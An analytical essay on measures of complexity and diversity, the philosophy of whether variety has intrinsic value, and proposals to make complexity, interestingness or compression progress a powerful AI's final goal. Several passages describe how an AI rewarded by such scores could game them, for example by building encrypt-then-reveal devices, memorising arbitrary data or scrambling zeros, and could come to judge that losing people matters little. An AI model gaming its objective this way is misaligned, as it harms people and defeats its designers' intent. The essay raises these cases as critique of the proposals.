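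Effective complexity also depends on which features the analyst counts as regularities and which as incidental. In a scan of a handwritten letter, someone reading the text can ignore the grain of the paper, but someone checking for forgery needs it as evidence. Sophistication still requires a choice, because the analyst has to set $c$, and a slight increase in $c$ can reduce a file's score from nearly the file's full length to almost nothing.

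### Logical depth

Pi differs from the other two files in how much work it takes to produce. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this called logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the shortest program that prints a file. If the shortest program is the most plausible explanation of the file's origin, its running time indicates how long a history the file plausibly has. The million zeros are shallow because printing them is quick. The coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program only has to copy them out.

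Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, gives this definition:

$$D_s(x) = \min\{T(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| - |p^*| < s\}$$

The depth of $x$ at significance level $s$ is the shortest running time $T(p)$ of any program $p$ that prints $x$ and can't itself be compressed by $s$ bits or more, meaning that $p^*$, the shortest program that prints $p$, is less than $s$ bits shorter than $p$. Bennett (2012) explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* that any hypothesis in which $x$ arose faster than its depth implies needs at least $s$ bits of ad hoc assumptions.

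The logical depth of pi's first million binary digits depends on the significance level $s$. A 100-character program computes the digits with a simple series, in roughly a trillion single-bit operations. A much faster method needs a program a few thousand bits longer. If that program can't be compressed by $s$ bits, it counts too, and the faster method sets the depth. A program that merely contains the digits can be compressed by nearly a million bits, because the 100-character program can regenerate them. It counts only if $s$ is about a million or more, and the digits are then as shallow as the coin flips. Antunes and colleagues show in *Theoretical Computer Science* that slight changes in the significance level can change logical depth drastically.

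Depth, unlike the other measures, obeys what Bennett calls the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. In his example, a flask of sterile nutrient could turn into a bacterial culture without violating thermodynamics, but it never does so quickly without a first bacterium. Adding that bacterium greatly increases the flask's depth, and the billions that grow from it add little more. Copying an object or padding it with zeros or random digits hardly changes its depth.

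Some writers have proposed depth as a goal for AI. A system can't raise its depth score quickly by a trick, but it can raise it with pointless work. Suppose it starts with a million zeros, scrambles them a trillion times by a fixed rule, and keeps only the result. If the scrambling has no shortcut, the resulting file is very deep, but it looks like coin flips to any reader. Aaronson and colleagues also object that short, fast programs can produce patterns that most people would call complex, so complexity doesn't require a long running time.

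Depth can't be used directly as a score, because proving that an object is deep takes exponential effort and, as Bennett points out, one can't prove that a shallow object is shallow. Aaronson and colleagues looked for an efficient way to approximate depth or sophistication in their experiments but knew of none.

### Half zeros, half noise

A good measure of complexity should be low for the zeros and the coin flips and high for something in between. One shortcut is to reward files that compress by a medium amount, since compressed size is easy to compute. Novels and photographs would presumably score higher than either extreme.

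But a file with 500,000 zeros followed by 500,000 coin flips also passes. It compresses to almost exactly half its length, and it contains only what the two extreme files contain. A system could hit any other target just as exactly by changing the proportion of zeros. This file scores low on both of the more careful measures, because its regularity ("the first half is all zeros") takes a few words to describe and a program can print the file as fast as it can copy out the random half. Bennett uses a similar case, zeros alternating with random bits, as an example of a shallow sequence.

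| File of a million bits | Size under gzip | Kolmogorov complexity | Effective complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | under 200 bytes | tiny | tiny | low |
| Coin flips | about 125,000 bytes | about 125,000 bytes | tiny | low |
| Digits of pi | about 125,000 bytes | about 100 bytes | about 100 bytes | higher, depending on $s$ |
| Half zeros, half coin flips | about 62,500 bytes | about 62,500 bytes | tiny | low |

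Only the gzip column contains scores that a computer can produce for any file. The entries in the other columns come from knowing how the files were made.

### A false peak in a simulated coffee cup

Aaronson and colleagues wanted to show that complexity rises and then falls as cream mixes into coffee. A cup with a layer of cream on top is easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, but the tendrils that form during mixing are not. The team simulated the cup as a square grid in which each cell holds cream or coffee, with cream filling the top half at the start. In one model, particles interact, and each step swaps a neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles. In the other, each cream particle wanders at random, unaffected by the other cream particles.

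To remove the random detail, the researchers replaced each cell with the average of the cells around it. They sorted these averages into three levels (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream) and compressed the result with gzip. The compressed size rose and then fell in both models, as they had predicted.

For the non-interacting particles, the rise in measured complexity was almost certainly an artifact of the measurement. When cream spreads evenly downwards, the averages form a smooth gradient, and some row always lies on the border between two levels. Small random differences push the cells in that row to one side or the other, so a nearly uniform row becomes a noisy pattern that gzip can't compress. The researchers then used seven levels instead of three and changed any cell within one level of its row's majority value to that value. This flattened the complexity curve for the non-interacting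 model and left a clear peak for the interacting one.

They could check the correction because the non-interacting model is simple enough to analyse. They proved that, with suitable averaging, the smoothed picture almost always has a very short description, because the size of the grid and the number of steps so far are enough to calculate the expected shade of every row. No such proof exists for the interacting model. Since compression gives only an upper limit on complexity, the interacting model's peak could in principle come from regularities that gzip missed.

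The error was harmless in a simulation that nobody was optimising. But if the three-level score had been a reward, a system could have raised it by producing smooth gradients with as many cells as possible near a border. The correction wouldn't work on other images, because it relies on knowing that the cream starts in horizontal layers.

Someone also has to choose how much detail to average away. Aaronson and colleagues accept that this choice may seem arbitrary, and ask whether the result would describe the object or only "various quirks of the human visual system". They answer that physics suggests natural choices. Particles interact with their neighbours, so it makes sense to average over nearby cells. This reasoning works well for coffee, but there is no equally obvious way to decide which details of a novel or a society to average away.

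### Integrated information

Another approach to organised complexity measures how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the best-known measure of this kind, integrated information or $\Phi$, as part of a theory that systems with higher $\Phi$ are more conscious. Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) that very simple systems can have an enormous $\Phi$.

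To compute $\Phi$, one divides a system's $n$ variables into two groups, $A$ and $B$. One sets the variables in $A$ at random, holds those in $B$ fixed, and measures how unpredictable the next state of $B$ becomes. That is the effective information from $A$ to $B$, and $\Phi(A,B)$ adds the effective information in the other direction:

$$\Phi(A,B) = EI(A\to B) + EI(B\to A)$$

$\Phi$ is the value of $\Phi(A,B)$ at the system's weakest division, the one where $\Phi(A,B)$ is smallest relative to the size of the smaller group. The size correction is needed because a group with only one variable can never exchange much information.

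Aaronson's counterexample treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and computes the polynomial's value at a series of points. CD and DVD players use this kind of calculation to correct errors because it spreads every input across all the outputs. This spreading also gives every possible division of the system the highest possible score relative to its size. All divisions then tie for weakest, which leaves $\Phi$ undefined, so Aaronson broke the tie by computing only half of the values and listing each one twice. This halved the real integration but gave $\Phi$ a definite value, equal to half of all the information in the system. With about $10^{14}$ variables, which he thought existing computers could handle, $\Phi$ would exceed any plausible limit for the human brain.

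Tononi didn't dispute the main point. In a reply that Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he offered an even simpler case, a flat square grid of XOR gates (circuits that output 1 when their two inputs differ). Its $\Phi$ grows with the square root of the number of gates, and Tononi accepted that a large grid would be conscious. He argued that seeing a blank wall is a richer experience than it seems, because one is aware of countless positions and the distances between them at once. He thought some physical mechanism has to specify all those relations, and that a grid does. He also thought we should test the theory against established facts about the brain, not intuitions about grids. For example, the cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects consciousness, and its wiring does look poorly suited to integrating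 information.

Aaronson replied that a definition has to get the clear cases right before anyone can trust it on hard ones. If a new thermometer shows boiling water as colder than ice, the thermometer is wrong. He added that the claim that the cerebellum isn't conscious is the same kind of judgement that Tononi refused to accept about grids.

Tononi's defence is available only to someone who thinks that $\Phi$ reveals a hidden fact, whoever is right about consciousness. A developer who adopted $\Phi$ as a proxy for organised complexity would already have an idea of what it should capture, and that idea would not include a DVD player's error correction. $\Phi$ may well rank parts of the brain correctly, but a system told to maximise it would have no reason to build anything like a brain, because plain arithmetic scores higher.

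### Complexity for a learner with limited computing power

Sophistication fails on swirling cream because it allows unlimited computing time. Finzi and colleagues start from the opposite assumption. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with a limited computing budget can learn from a dataset $X$. They consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to possible datasets within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

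$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}$$

The length of the chosen program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity. The other term is the length of the data's description given that program, and it measures what still looks random to the observer. The output of a secure random-number generator has almost no epiplexity, even though a short program produces it, because no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can find the pattern. The digits of pi also have low epiplexity, however much time the observer has. An observer with enough time needs only the short program that generates them, and the digits look random to an observer with too little time.

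Researchers can estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data. The loss measures how badly the network predicts each new piece of data, and it falls as the network learns. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is small for trivial data, because the loss drops at once, and for random data, because the loss never drops. The estimate is close to compression progress, which is how much an observer shortens its description of the data by learning a better model. A stricter method trains a second network on data generated by the first and is typically two to ten times slower. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets alike.

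The measure worked as intended on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, using three rules that are about equally short. Rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, gave little structure and little randomness. Rule 30 gave almost pure randomness. Rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide, gave a lot of structure.

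Epiplexity is most useful for choosing training data. Finzi and colleagues compared equal amounts of English text, chess games and small images, and found the most structure in the text and the least in the images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random detail, so ranking the datasets by compressed size would have put the images first. In another test, they trained models on chess games written in two ways. The version with the final position before the moves was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it were no better at chess puzzles but clearly better at judging who was ahead.

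Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for a given task, and the mixed chess result illustrates this limit. The practical estimate can also be high for dull structure. A network trained on an invented telephone directory, with random numbers and every entry repeated many times, would slowly memorise it. The loss would fall for a long time, so the area under the loss curve would be large. A system rewarded for raising this estimate could therefore keep producing arbitrary facts for the network to memorise.

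Epiplexity also changes with the observer. For rule 54, it rose at first as the network got more computing power, because the network learned more about the moving shapes. Past a threshold, it dropped abruptly, probably because the network had enough computing power to apply the short rule step by step and no longer needed to model the shapes. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a similar effect in simulated markets, whose measured structure can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data. A developer can largely avoid the problem by using the same test network and amount of computing power for every dataset. But if a system scored the world by epiplexity measured with itself as the observer, the score could fall without any change in the world, because the system had come to understand it better.

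## Whether variety is good in itself

Even a perfect measure of diversity wouldn't show that more diversity is better. A varied set of tools has instrumental value, meaning that it is valuable because of the jobs it can do. If a single tool could do all of them, throwing the others away would be no loss. Something has intrinsic value if its existence is good regardless of its effects or its relation to anything else. A developer who thinks diversity is only instrumentally valuable should reward it only where it helps. The case for making diversity a final goal is much stronger if it is good in itself.

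Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, also separate intrinsic value from final value, the value of something people want as an end. Collectors may want Napoleon's hat as an end, but only because of its relation to Napoleon, so its value isn't intrinsic. Baum and Owe argue that diversity can be intrinsically valuable even though it depends on relations between things. A frog on its own isn't diverse, but a frog and a human together form a group, and diversity is a property of that group just as height is a property of a person.

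According to *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity* (Morrow, 2023), philosophers who argue about biodiversity often mean different things by "intrinsic value". Some take it to imply that we have duties to the thing itself, as we do to people, while others take it to be an objective feature of states of the world. Morrow defends only a weak sense, in which any value that isn't instrumental is intrinsic. Many people sincerely value the variety of life in this sense, and Morrow puts the burden of proof on those who would exclude that value from decisions. This is a reason to give biodiversity some weight, but it doesn't determine how much.

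### A capsule, a box and a genie

Baum and Owe use three thought experiments to ask whether diversity of any kind has intrinsic value, even among household objects. In the first, the universe is about to vanish, and humanity can fill one capsule that will survive. The contents will never affect anyone, so there is no instrumental reason to prefer one set to another. Baum and Owe would send a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups.

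That preference might still depend on the objects' relation to humanity, because they would be its last relics. Baum and Owe therefore replace them with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, which have never existed before and are known only to differ from each other. Baum and Owe would still choose one of each, and would hope for the same result if the choice were random. They conclude with confidence that diversity is intrinsically valuable in at least some cases. But someone who has no idea what a dombit is may also want one of each to avoid ending up with three bad things. The two cases are more convincing together than either is alone, because the cups don't have this problem and the invented objects aren't relics.

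The second thought experiment is a box that maximises the diversity of whatever someone puts in it, without drawbacks or other changes. It tests whether more diversity is still better at very large amounts. The philosopher Katie McShane has argued that a world could have too much biodiversity, with so many different kinds of thing that it lacks any unity. Baum and Owe reply that the obvious harm of too much biodiversity is instrumental, because the ecosystem stops working, and the box rules that out by design. They are somewhat drawn to a moderate amount of diversity, but suspect that this preference comes from taste in art and the limits of human minds. They tentatively favour maximising diversity.

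If all 100 items in the box belong to different types, variety is at its maximum, but the overall pattern is monotonous because every type occurs exactly once. Baum and Owe would prefer 80 to 90 types, with some more common than others. That choice would reduce diversity under Stirling's definition, which treats even shares as more diverse. They therefore support maximising a measure that they have only sketched, and only when all else is equal, which is never the case in a real system with limited resources.

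In the third thought experiment, a genie rearranges the whole cosmos into whatever has the most moral value, so diversity has to compete with other goods. If one arrangement of atoms produces the most wellbeing, the way to maximise wellbeing may be to repeat it everywhere, which would make the cosmos extremely uniform. The authors disagree about how to weigh diversity here. One would use it only to break ties between outcomes that are equally good in other respects. This would rarely change anything, since two different arrangements would seldom produce exactly the same wellbeing. The other would give up a little wellbeing for more diversity. Both think that diversity matters little when other intrinsic values are at stake, although they list this among their less certain findings.

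### Bank robbers, prisons and poverty

Several of the objections that Baum and Owe survey show only that diversity isn't the sole value, and Baum and Owe never claimed it was. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that in a world with many species, losing one hardly reduces biodiversity, yet some environmentalists care greatly about every extinction. They must also value something else, such as the species itself. Mathieu Bouville observed that prisons hold fewer women than men, so imprisoning more women would make them more diverse. Nobody should do that, but that may be because other considerations outweigh diversity.

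The legal scholar Patrick Shin more directly attacked the idea that diversity has intrinsic value. He thought it absurd to care about the racial diversity of a gang of violent bank robbers, or of their hostages. If diversity matters only in certain settings, such as education, then its value comes from the setting and isn't intrinsic. Baum and Owe have a different intuition. They would choose a racially diverse group if the capsule had to carry three bank robbers whose lives would go equally well either way. Neither side offers much argument that would persuade someone who doesn't already share its intuition.

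Bouville and the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar also argue that where more of something is better, diversity in the amount of it is often bad. A healthy population becomes more diverse when some people fall ill, and a wealthy one when some become poor. Baum and Owe answer that these are different amounts of one thing, while people who value diversity usually mean different types. This is a good answer to the philosophical question, but it depends heavily on the choice of categories. A system that maximised diversity with levels of health as its categories would have a reason to make people ill.

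### Why common principles favour identical lives

The most detailed theory of the value of variety is in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of joint work with Christian Tarsney. MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, hardly any two lives are alike, and the best are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives exactly the same life. MacAskill thinks that Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles together imply that it is worse:

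- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same individuals, and one world is better for somebody and worse for nobody, then it is the better world.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Variety is a world of three people, with welfare levels of 98, 99 and 100. In a second world, the first two are also at 100, but no one's life is more like anyone else's than before. By Pareto, the second world is better than Variety. A third world, Homogeneity, contains three copies of Variety's best-off person, all at 100. The second and third worlds have the same welfare levels, so by Anonymity they are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

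MacAskill rejects the step that uses Anonymity because that principle ignores everything about a life except its welfare level. He restricts both Anonymity and Pareto to comparisons that hold the types of life fixed. Without this restriction, Pareto would imply that making the same three people identical is an improvement if it makes them slightly happier.

Whether variety is good in itself could matter in practice if digital minds are possible. A civilisation could search for the kind of mind that produces the most welfare from given resources and then copy it endlessly. According to Forethought's draft, nearly every existing theory of how to compare populations implies that it should.

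### Four arguments for variety

MacAskill's first argument asks the reader to imagine a wonderful moment, such as falling in love, that is far better than anything people have experienced so far. This moment never happens, because the whole universe is filled with repetitions of another moment that is very slightly better. This seems to him a tremendous loss. He connects the intuition with the principle of plenitude, a tradition running from Plato to Leibniz, which holds that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile life and not only the best kind. Baum and Owe quote a similar point from Thomas Aquinas, that an angel is better than a stone, but it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. However, an all-powerful God has unlimited resources, so one can accept the principle of plenitude and still deny that variety is worth any sacrifice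 when resources are limited.

The second argument starts from a single life. Most people offered an extremely long life would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to feel bored. Some utilitarians judge a world by asking how good it would be to live through every life in it, one after another. On that approach, a preference for variety within one life is also a reason to want variety across lives.

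Many goods seem to have special value the first time they exist. The original of Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than a replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. Forethought's draft suggests that the same may be true of lives or experiences.

The fourth argument is that valuing variety helps with older problems in population ethics, but only if the theory takes a particular form.

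### Value that levels off

MacAskill's proposal is that similar experiences add less and less value as they accumulate. In a simplified version, write $w_t$ for the total welfare of all experiences of type $t$, and let the value of a world without suffering be

$$V = \sum_t \left(1 - e^{-w_t}\right).$$

The function $1-e^{-w}$ is zero when there is no welfare and rises by smaller and smaller amounts as welfare is added, never exceeding 1. Ten units of welfare in a single type give a value of about 1.0, while one unit in each of ten types gives about 6.3, a difference that no amount of extra welfare in the single type could make up.

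Like a Hill number, this value depends heavily on how finely one divides the types. Suppose that 1,000 people have slightly different experiences, each with 0.01 units of welfare. The same world gets very different scores:

| Number of types, with 1,000 people divided equally among them | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 6.32 |
| 1,000 | 9.95 |

The differences between these people don't affect the value when there is only one type, but with 1,000 types the value is almost the simple total of 10, as if no two people had similar experiences.

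The full Saturation View replaces separate types with a map on which similar types lie close together. Each experience contributes to its own location and to a small area around it. Write $I^+(s)$ for the positive welfare that reaches location $s$ and $I^-(s)$ for the suffering that reaches it. Then

$$V = \int C(s)\,\big[\varphi(I^+(s)) - \varphi(I^-(s))\big]\,d\mu(s),$$

where $\varphi$ is a levelling-off function such as $1-e^{-w}$, $C(s)$ is the most value that location $s$ can provide, and $\mu$ measures the size of each region. In a toy version with nine types on a square grid, a single type can reach at most six cells. A world of copies therefore stays below a value of 6 however large it grows, while a varied world can approach 9.

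With a map, a small change in an experience no longer creates a wholly new type. But someone still has to choose the distances, the sizes of the regions and how far each experience reaches. MacAskill says that moral judgement can settle these choices, so that the map captures only "variety worth having". He leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could settle them instead. If moral judgement settles them, one can't measure variety first and then ask whether it is good, because the measure already depends on the answer. An embedding trained to place similar texts together would not provide a map of the variety worth having.

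MacAskill prefers a function that stays almost linear until the number of near-copies is enormous, perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions. A second copy of a happy life would then add almost as much value as the first, whereas the simple formula might suggest that it adds almost none. For ordinary populations, the view would work much like adding up welfare.

Because total value has an upper limit, the view avoids what philosophers call fanaticism, the willingness to give up a very good outcome for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. If a guaranteed outcome has 90% of the greatest possible value, a gamble that produces nothing if it fails must have more than a 90% chance of success to be better.

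Its answer to the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better, is less satisfying. Diminishing returns don't block the conclusion, because in the simple formula, enough barely good experiences of every type bring the value as close to the maximum as excellent ones can. Forethought's draft therefore also assumes that barely good experiences can fill only a limited part of the map. One defence is that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in barely good forms. The other appeals to moral judgements, including the judgement that the conclusion is repugnant, but a theory deserves little credit for avoiding a conclusion that one of its assumptions was chosen to block.

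### Does anyone gain from variety?

Critics suspect that MacAskill counts the benefits of variety twice. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a reader argues that people in a world of copies would be much less happy because they would never meet anyone different from themselves. Variety seems better because it is better for the people who live in it, and their welfare levels should already include that. MacAskill replies that most people would still choose variety in a long life without boredom. Critics can answer that nobody has ever experienced endless repetition without boredom, so nobody can reliably imagine it. This seems a fair reason to distrust that argument, the second of his two. It has less force against the first, about the moment of love that never happens, because people can judge that case without imagining living through the repetition.

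A second objection is that no individual gains from variety across lives. Under the simple formula, ten identical people with one unit of welfare each have a combined value of 1.0. Ten entirely different people with 0.2 units each have a value of 1.8, so they count as the better population even though each person has 80% less welfare. Because MacAskill's preferred function caps the value of any one type, it would also produce such reversals, but only in enormous populations.

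MacAskill accepts that nobody is better off, and says that the claim concerns the pattern of the world as a whole. He compares it with the belief that nature is valuable in itself. Anyone who believes that must accept that a world that has lost its forests can be worse overall even if everyone in it is slightly better off. He adds that choosing a varied life makes some moments worse than they could have been, but can make the life as a whole better. The first comparison will not persuade someone who thinks that only welfare matters, since they will also deny that nature has intrinsic value. The second works only if separate people are relevantly like moments of one life, which many critics of utilitarianism deny.

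Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a different criticism. It accepts that variety is important, but argues that people discover what is worth caring about by living, and that no planner can write that knowledge down in advance and compute with it. This leaves open whether variety has intrinsic value, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants a machine to maximise the formula.

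### Varied lives or varied experiences

Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, defends a related view called heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different". On this view, a world's value depends on how much wellbeing it contains, how fairly that wellbeing is distributed, and how diverse people's subjective experiences are. Other kinds of diversity matter only through their effects on experience. Livermore's main example is a society choosing between many space colonies with genetically identical founding populations and fewer colonies with different ones. The identical colonies would contain more wellbeing in total, and Livermore stipulates that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere. Anyone who still thinks the identical colonies are worse in some way has a reason to accept the view.

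The view has an uncomfortable consequence for people who already exist. Suppose a medicine can save either a small group with a rare culture or an equal number of people from a large, uniform culture. Diversity is then a reason to save the small group, which seems to conflict with treating everyone with equal respect. Livermore allows that equal respect may outweigh diversity in this case, and that diversity may have more influence on decisions about which people come to exist.

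MacAskill tries to reduce this problem by applying his theory to experiences instead of whole lives. Otherwise, as Forethought's draft puts it, the theory would favour helping "weirdos" over "normies" even when the normies are worse off. Livermore leans towards whole lives, because it is hard to divide a life into separate experiences. The choice can change how two worlds compare. For example, two worlds might each contain three people who have three experiences each, drawn from the kinds X, Y and Z. In the first world, all three people have X, then Y, then Z. In the second, their lives are XYZ, XYY and XZZ. Both worlds contain each kind of experience three times, so they are equally diverse in experiences, but only the second contains different lives.

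### Varied suffering

If varied joys are better than identical ones, varied torments might also be worse. MacAskill compares a hell in which everyone suffers a different form of torture with one in which everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in the first. He has a weak intuition that the varied hell is worse, even though it contains slightly less total suffering. Baum and Owe consider three people in excruciating pain in the capsule and tentatively prefer that they all have the same type of pain, but say their intuitions are unreliable here. Livermore thinks it most plausible that suffering is equally bad whether it is rare or common.

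Applying the levelling-off function to suffering causes a worse problem, which MacAskill calls cheap suffering. In the simple formula, the first unit of a given type of suffering reduces the value of the world by 0.63, but after ten units, another reduces it by less than 0.00003. According to the formula, adding that unit along with 0.0001 units of a new kind of joy would make the world better, even though one more person suffers just as badly as the first did.

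One could avoid this by letting the badness of suffering add up without limit, but then fanaticism returns. A tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh an almost certain utopia, and it would be right to accept enormous guaranteed suffering to avoid that chance. MacAskill argues that any theory with a limit on how bad a world can be will similarly imply that additional suffering can matter very little, once people maximise expected value under uncertainty. He has also suggested treating all suffering as a single type, which removes the difference between the two hells but doesn't by itself make additional suffering matter as much as the first. Forethought's draft describes highly negative worlds as the strongest argument against the view.

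### Boredom, and whether diversity could be the only value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that a powerful system that doesn't value variety would not keep producing it just because exploring is useful. A system whose goal is to make paperclips will explore different ways of making them only while further search is likely to bring a net gain, and will then use the best method it has found repeatedly. Evolution gave humans boredom because it helped them explore, but we now want novelty for its own sake. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It would fill the universe with a single highly optimised experience, repeated until the end of time.

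Yudkowsky presents this as a fact about human values and does not claim that every rational mind would share it. The preference varies even among humans. One commenter on the essay pointed out that some people play the same racing game thousands of times and still enjoy it. In the essay, only some kinds of novelty matter. Replaying a game level with slightly different pixel colours is still repetition, and breathing is repetitive but nobody needs it to vary. Too strong a demand for novelty would also be bad, because people would never play one game long enough to get good at it.

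None of these authors thinks that diversity is the only thing of value. Yudkowsky describes other minds that are each missing a different value, including one that makes endless real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. For Livermore, diversity counts alongside the amount and distribution of wellbeing, and for Baum and Owe it is a minor value. Morrow denies that intrinsic value would justify spending unlimited resources on biodiversity. MacAskill gives variety the largest role, but in his formula an experience with no welfare adds nothing, however unusual it is. Livermore considers and rejects the view that comes closest to valuing diversity alone, in which only the rarity of an experience matters and not whether it is good. On that view, it could be better for a person to suffer in some unheard-of way than to live an ordinary happy life.

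## Complexity, diversity or interestingness as the final goal of a powerful AI

Several people have proposed giving a powerful AI one simple final goal, such as learning as much as possible or making the world more complex. They hope this goal would lead the AI to do science, make art and keep humanity alive, even though nobody knows how to write out human values in full.

### Compression progress

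The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks that curiosity is a drive to find data that one can learn to compress. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he postulates that intelligent agents "function or should function" this way.

The agent stores its whole history of observations and keeps looking for a shorter program that regenerates it. Write $h_t$ for the history up to time $t$, $p_t$ for the best program found by then, and $C(p,h)$ for the number of bits needed to describe the history $h$ using $p$. The reward is

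$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t,\, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1},\, h_{t+1}).$$

Both terms use the same history, so the agent's reward depends only on how much its better program shortens the description of that history. The agent gets no reward for observing a blank wall, which it can already compress, or television static, which no program can compress. Discovering a scientific law brings a large reward because the law shortens the description of many observations at once.

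At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber used compression progress to explain curiosity, art, science, music and humour (The New Atlantis, 2009). According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, he also proposed it as the best and most moral goal for an AI. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky recalls objecting from the audience that science does help an agent compress what it observes, but a machine that encrypts data and then reveals the key helps far more.

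For example, the AI could build a device that secretly picks a random 128-bit seed and uses it to generate a million bits that look random. The device shows the AI the million bits and then the seed. Without a way to use the seed, the AI's best description of this data is a plain copy, which takes 1,000,128 bits. With the seed and the generating program, which might take 5,000 bits, the description shrinks to 5,128 bits, so the AI has made 995,000 bits of progress. In the next round it already has the program, so it makes almost the full million bits of progress. It can build as many of these devices as it has material for, and they involve no science, art or people. A theory that halved the description of a million-bit dataset would yield about half as much progress, and only once.

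*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits a very similar objection to Steve Rayhawk and shows that whether it succeeds depends on whether $C$ counts running time. If $C$ ignores running time, the AI has a short description of the million bits before it sees the seed, namely a program that tries all $2^{128}$ seeds until one reproduces the start of the sequence. Learning the seed then saves nothing. If $C$ adds the logarithm of the running time, learning the seed saves only about seven bits.

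No real computer can try $2^{128}$ seeds, though, and Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with limited computing power. A cost function that ignored this limit would also remove most of the reward for science. A search through all short programs would eventually find any short theory that fits the data the AI already has, so finding the theory by cleverness would bring the AI almost no reward.

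Looks suggests weighting compression progress by how important the data is, giving zero weight to the output of such a device and positive weight to books or pictures of faces. This would stop the trick, but someone would have to decide in advance how much every kind of data matters. That is close to writing out human values, which the single principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

Compression progress also measures only what an agent has already learned, while a curious agent has to choose what to study next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They look at the shortest program that produces an object within $r$ steps. As $r$ grows, shorter programs become available, and each drop in length is a discovery. They prove that the probability of another drop falls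 exponentially with the gap since the last one. Expected progress also depends on which objects one assumes are likely. It is quadratically higher under the assumption that objects with short programs are more likely than under an assumption based on length alone. Experiments with three simple but universal computing systems supported both results.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber call a new object interesting in context when it and the agent's existing knowledge have a much shorter description together than separately. They want to help self-improving systems choose their own training data, and they don't present the measure as a complete goal for an AI. It is still open to Yudkowsky's objection, because the revealed seed fits the definition about as well as anything could.

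### Organised complexity as a universal value

In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose organised complexity as a value that any agent could adopt, including robots and extraterrestrials. They measure it by logical depth, which is roughly the computing time needed to produce an object from its shortest description. People value living things, symphonies and scientific theories, all of which took a long time to develop and would be hard to rebuild. The proposal therefore explains why killing is wrong and why the last members of a species matter especially. Unlike a declaration of human rights, it would also cover a planet full of alien life.

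It has three imperatives: preserve organised complexity, increase it, and promote whatever does either. The third is recursive. A composer who writes a piece adds complexity directly, a recording helps preserve the piece, a library preserves the recording, and a government that funds libraries through taxes supports all of this.

Vidal and Delahaye suggest that organised complexity could replace happiness as the quantity that utilitarians maximise. One then has to decide how to combine the complexity of different parts of the world, $C_1$ to $C_n$, and they list five ways of doing so. The table compares three identical works, each with a depth of 10, with three unrelated works whose depths are 12, 8 and 4. (It assumes that the depths of unrelated works roughly add up when one considers them together.)

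| Approach | Quantity to maximise | Three identical works | Three unrelated works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | depth of everything together | about 10 | about 24 |
| Additive | sum of the depths | 30 | 24 |
| Egalitarian | smallest depth | 10 | 4 |
| Elitist | largest depth | 10 | 12 |
| Nashian | product of the depths | 1,000 | 384 |

Vidal and Delahaye don't choose among the five, and they fairly point out that anyone who wants to maximise happiness faces the same choice. But a powerful AI would act very differently depending on the choice. It could mass-produce copies of the deepest object it had under the additive approach, or put all its resources into a single object under the elitist one.

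The global approach avoids mass production because exact copies add almost no organised complexity. Vidal and Delahaye accept that destroying one of 100 copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last one. This is alarming when applied to people, because if a sufficiently detailed scan counts as a copy of a person, killing the person afterwards destroys almost no organised complexity. They also say that losing an old structure, such as Galileo's telescope, matters less when something else, such as a modern telescope, performs its function. An AI that could do everything people do might conclude that losing people matters less too.

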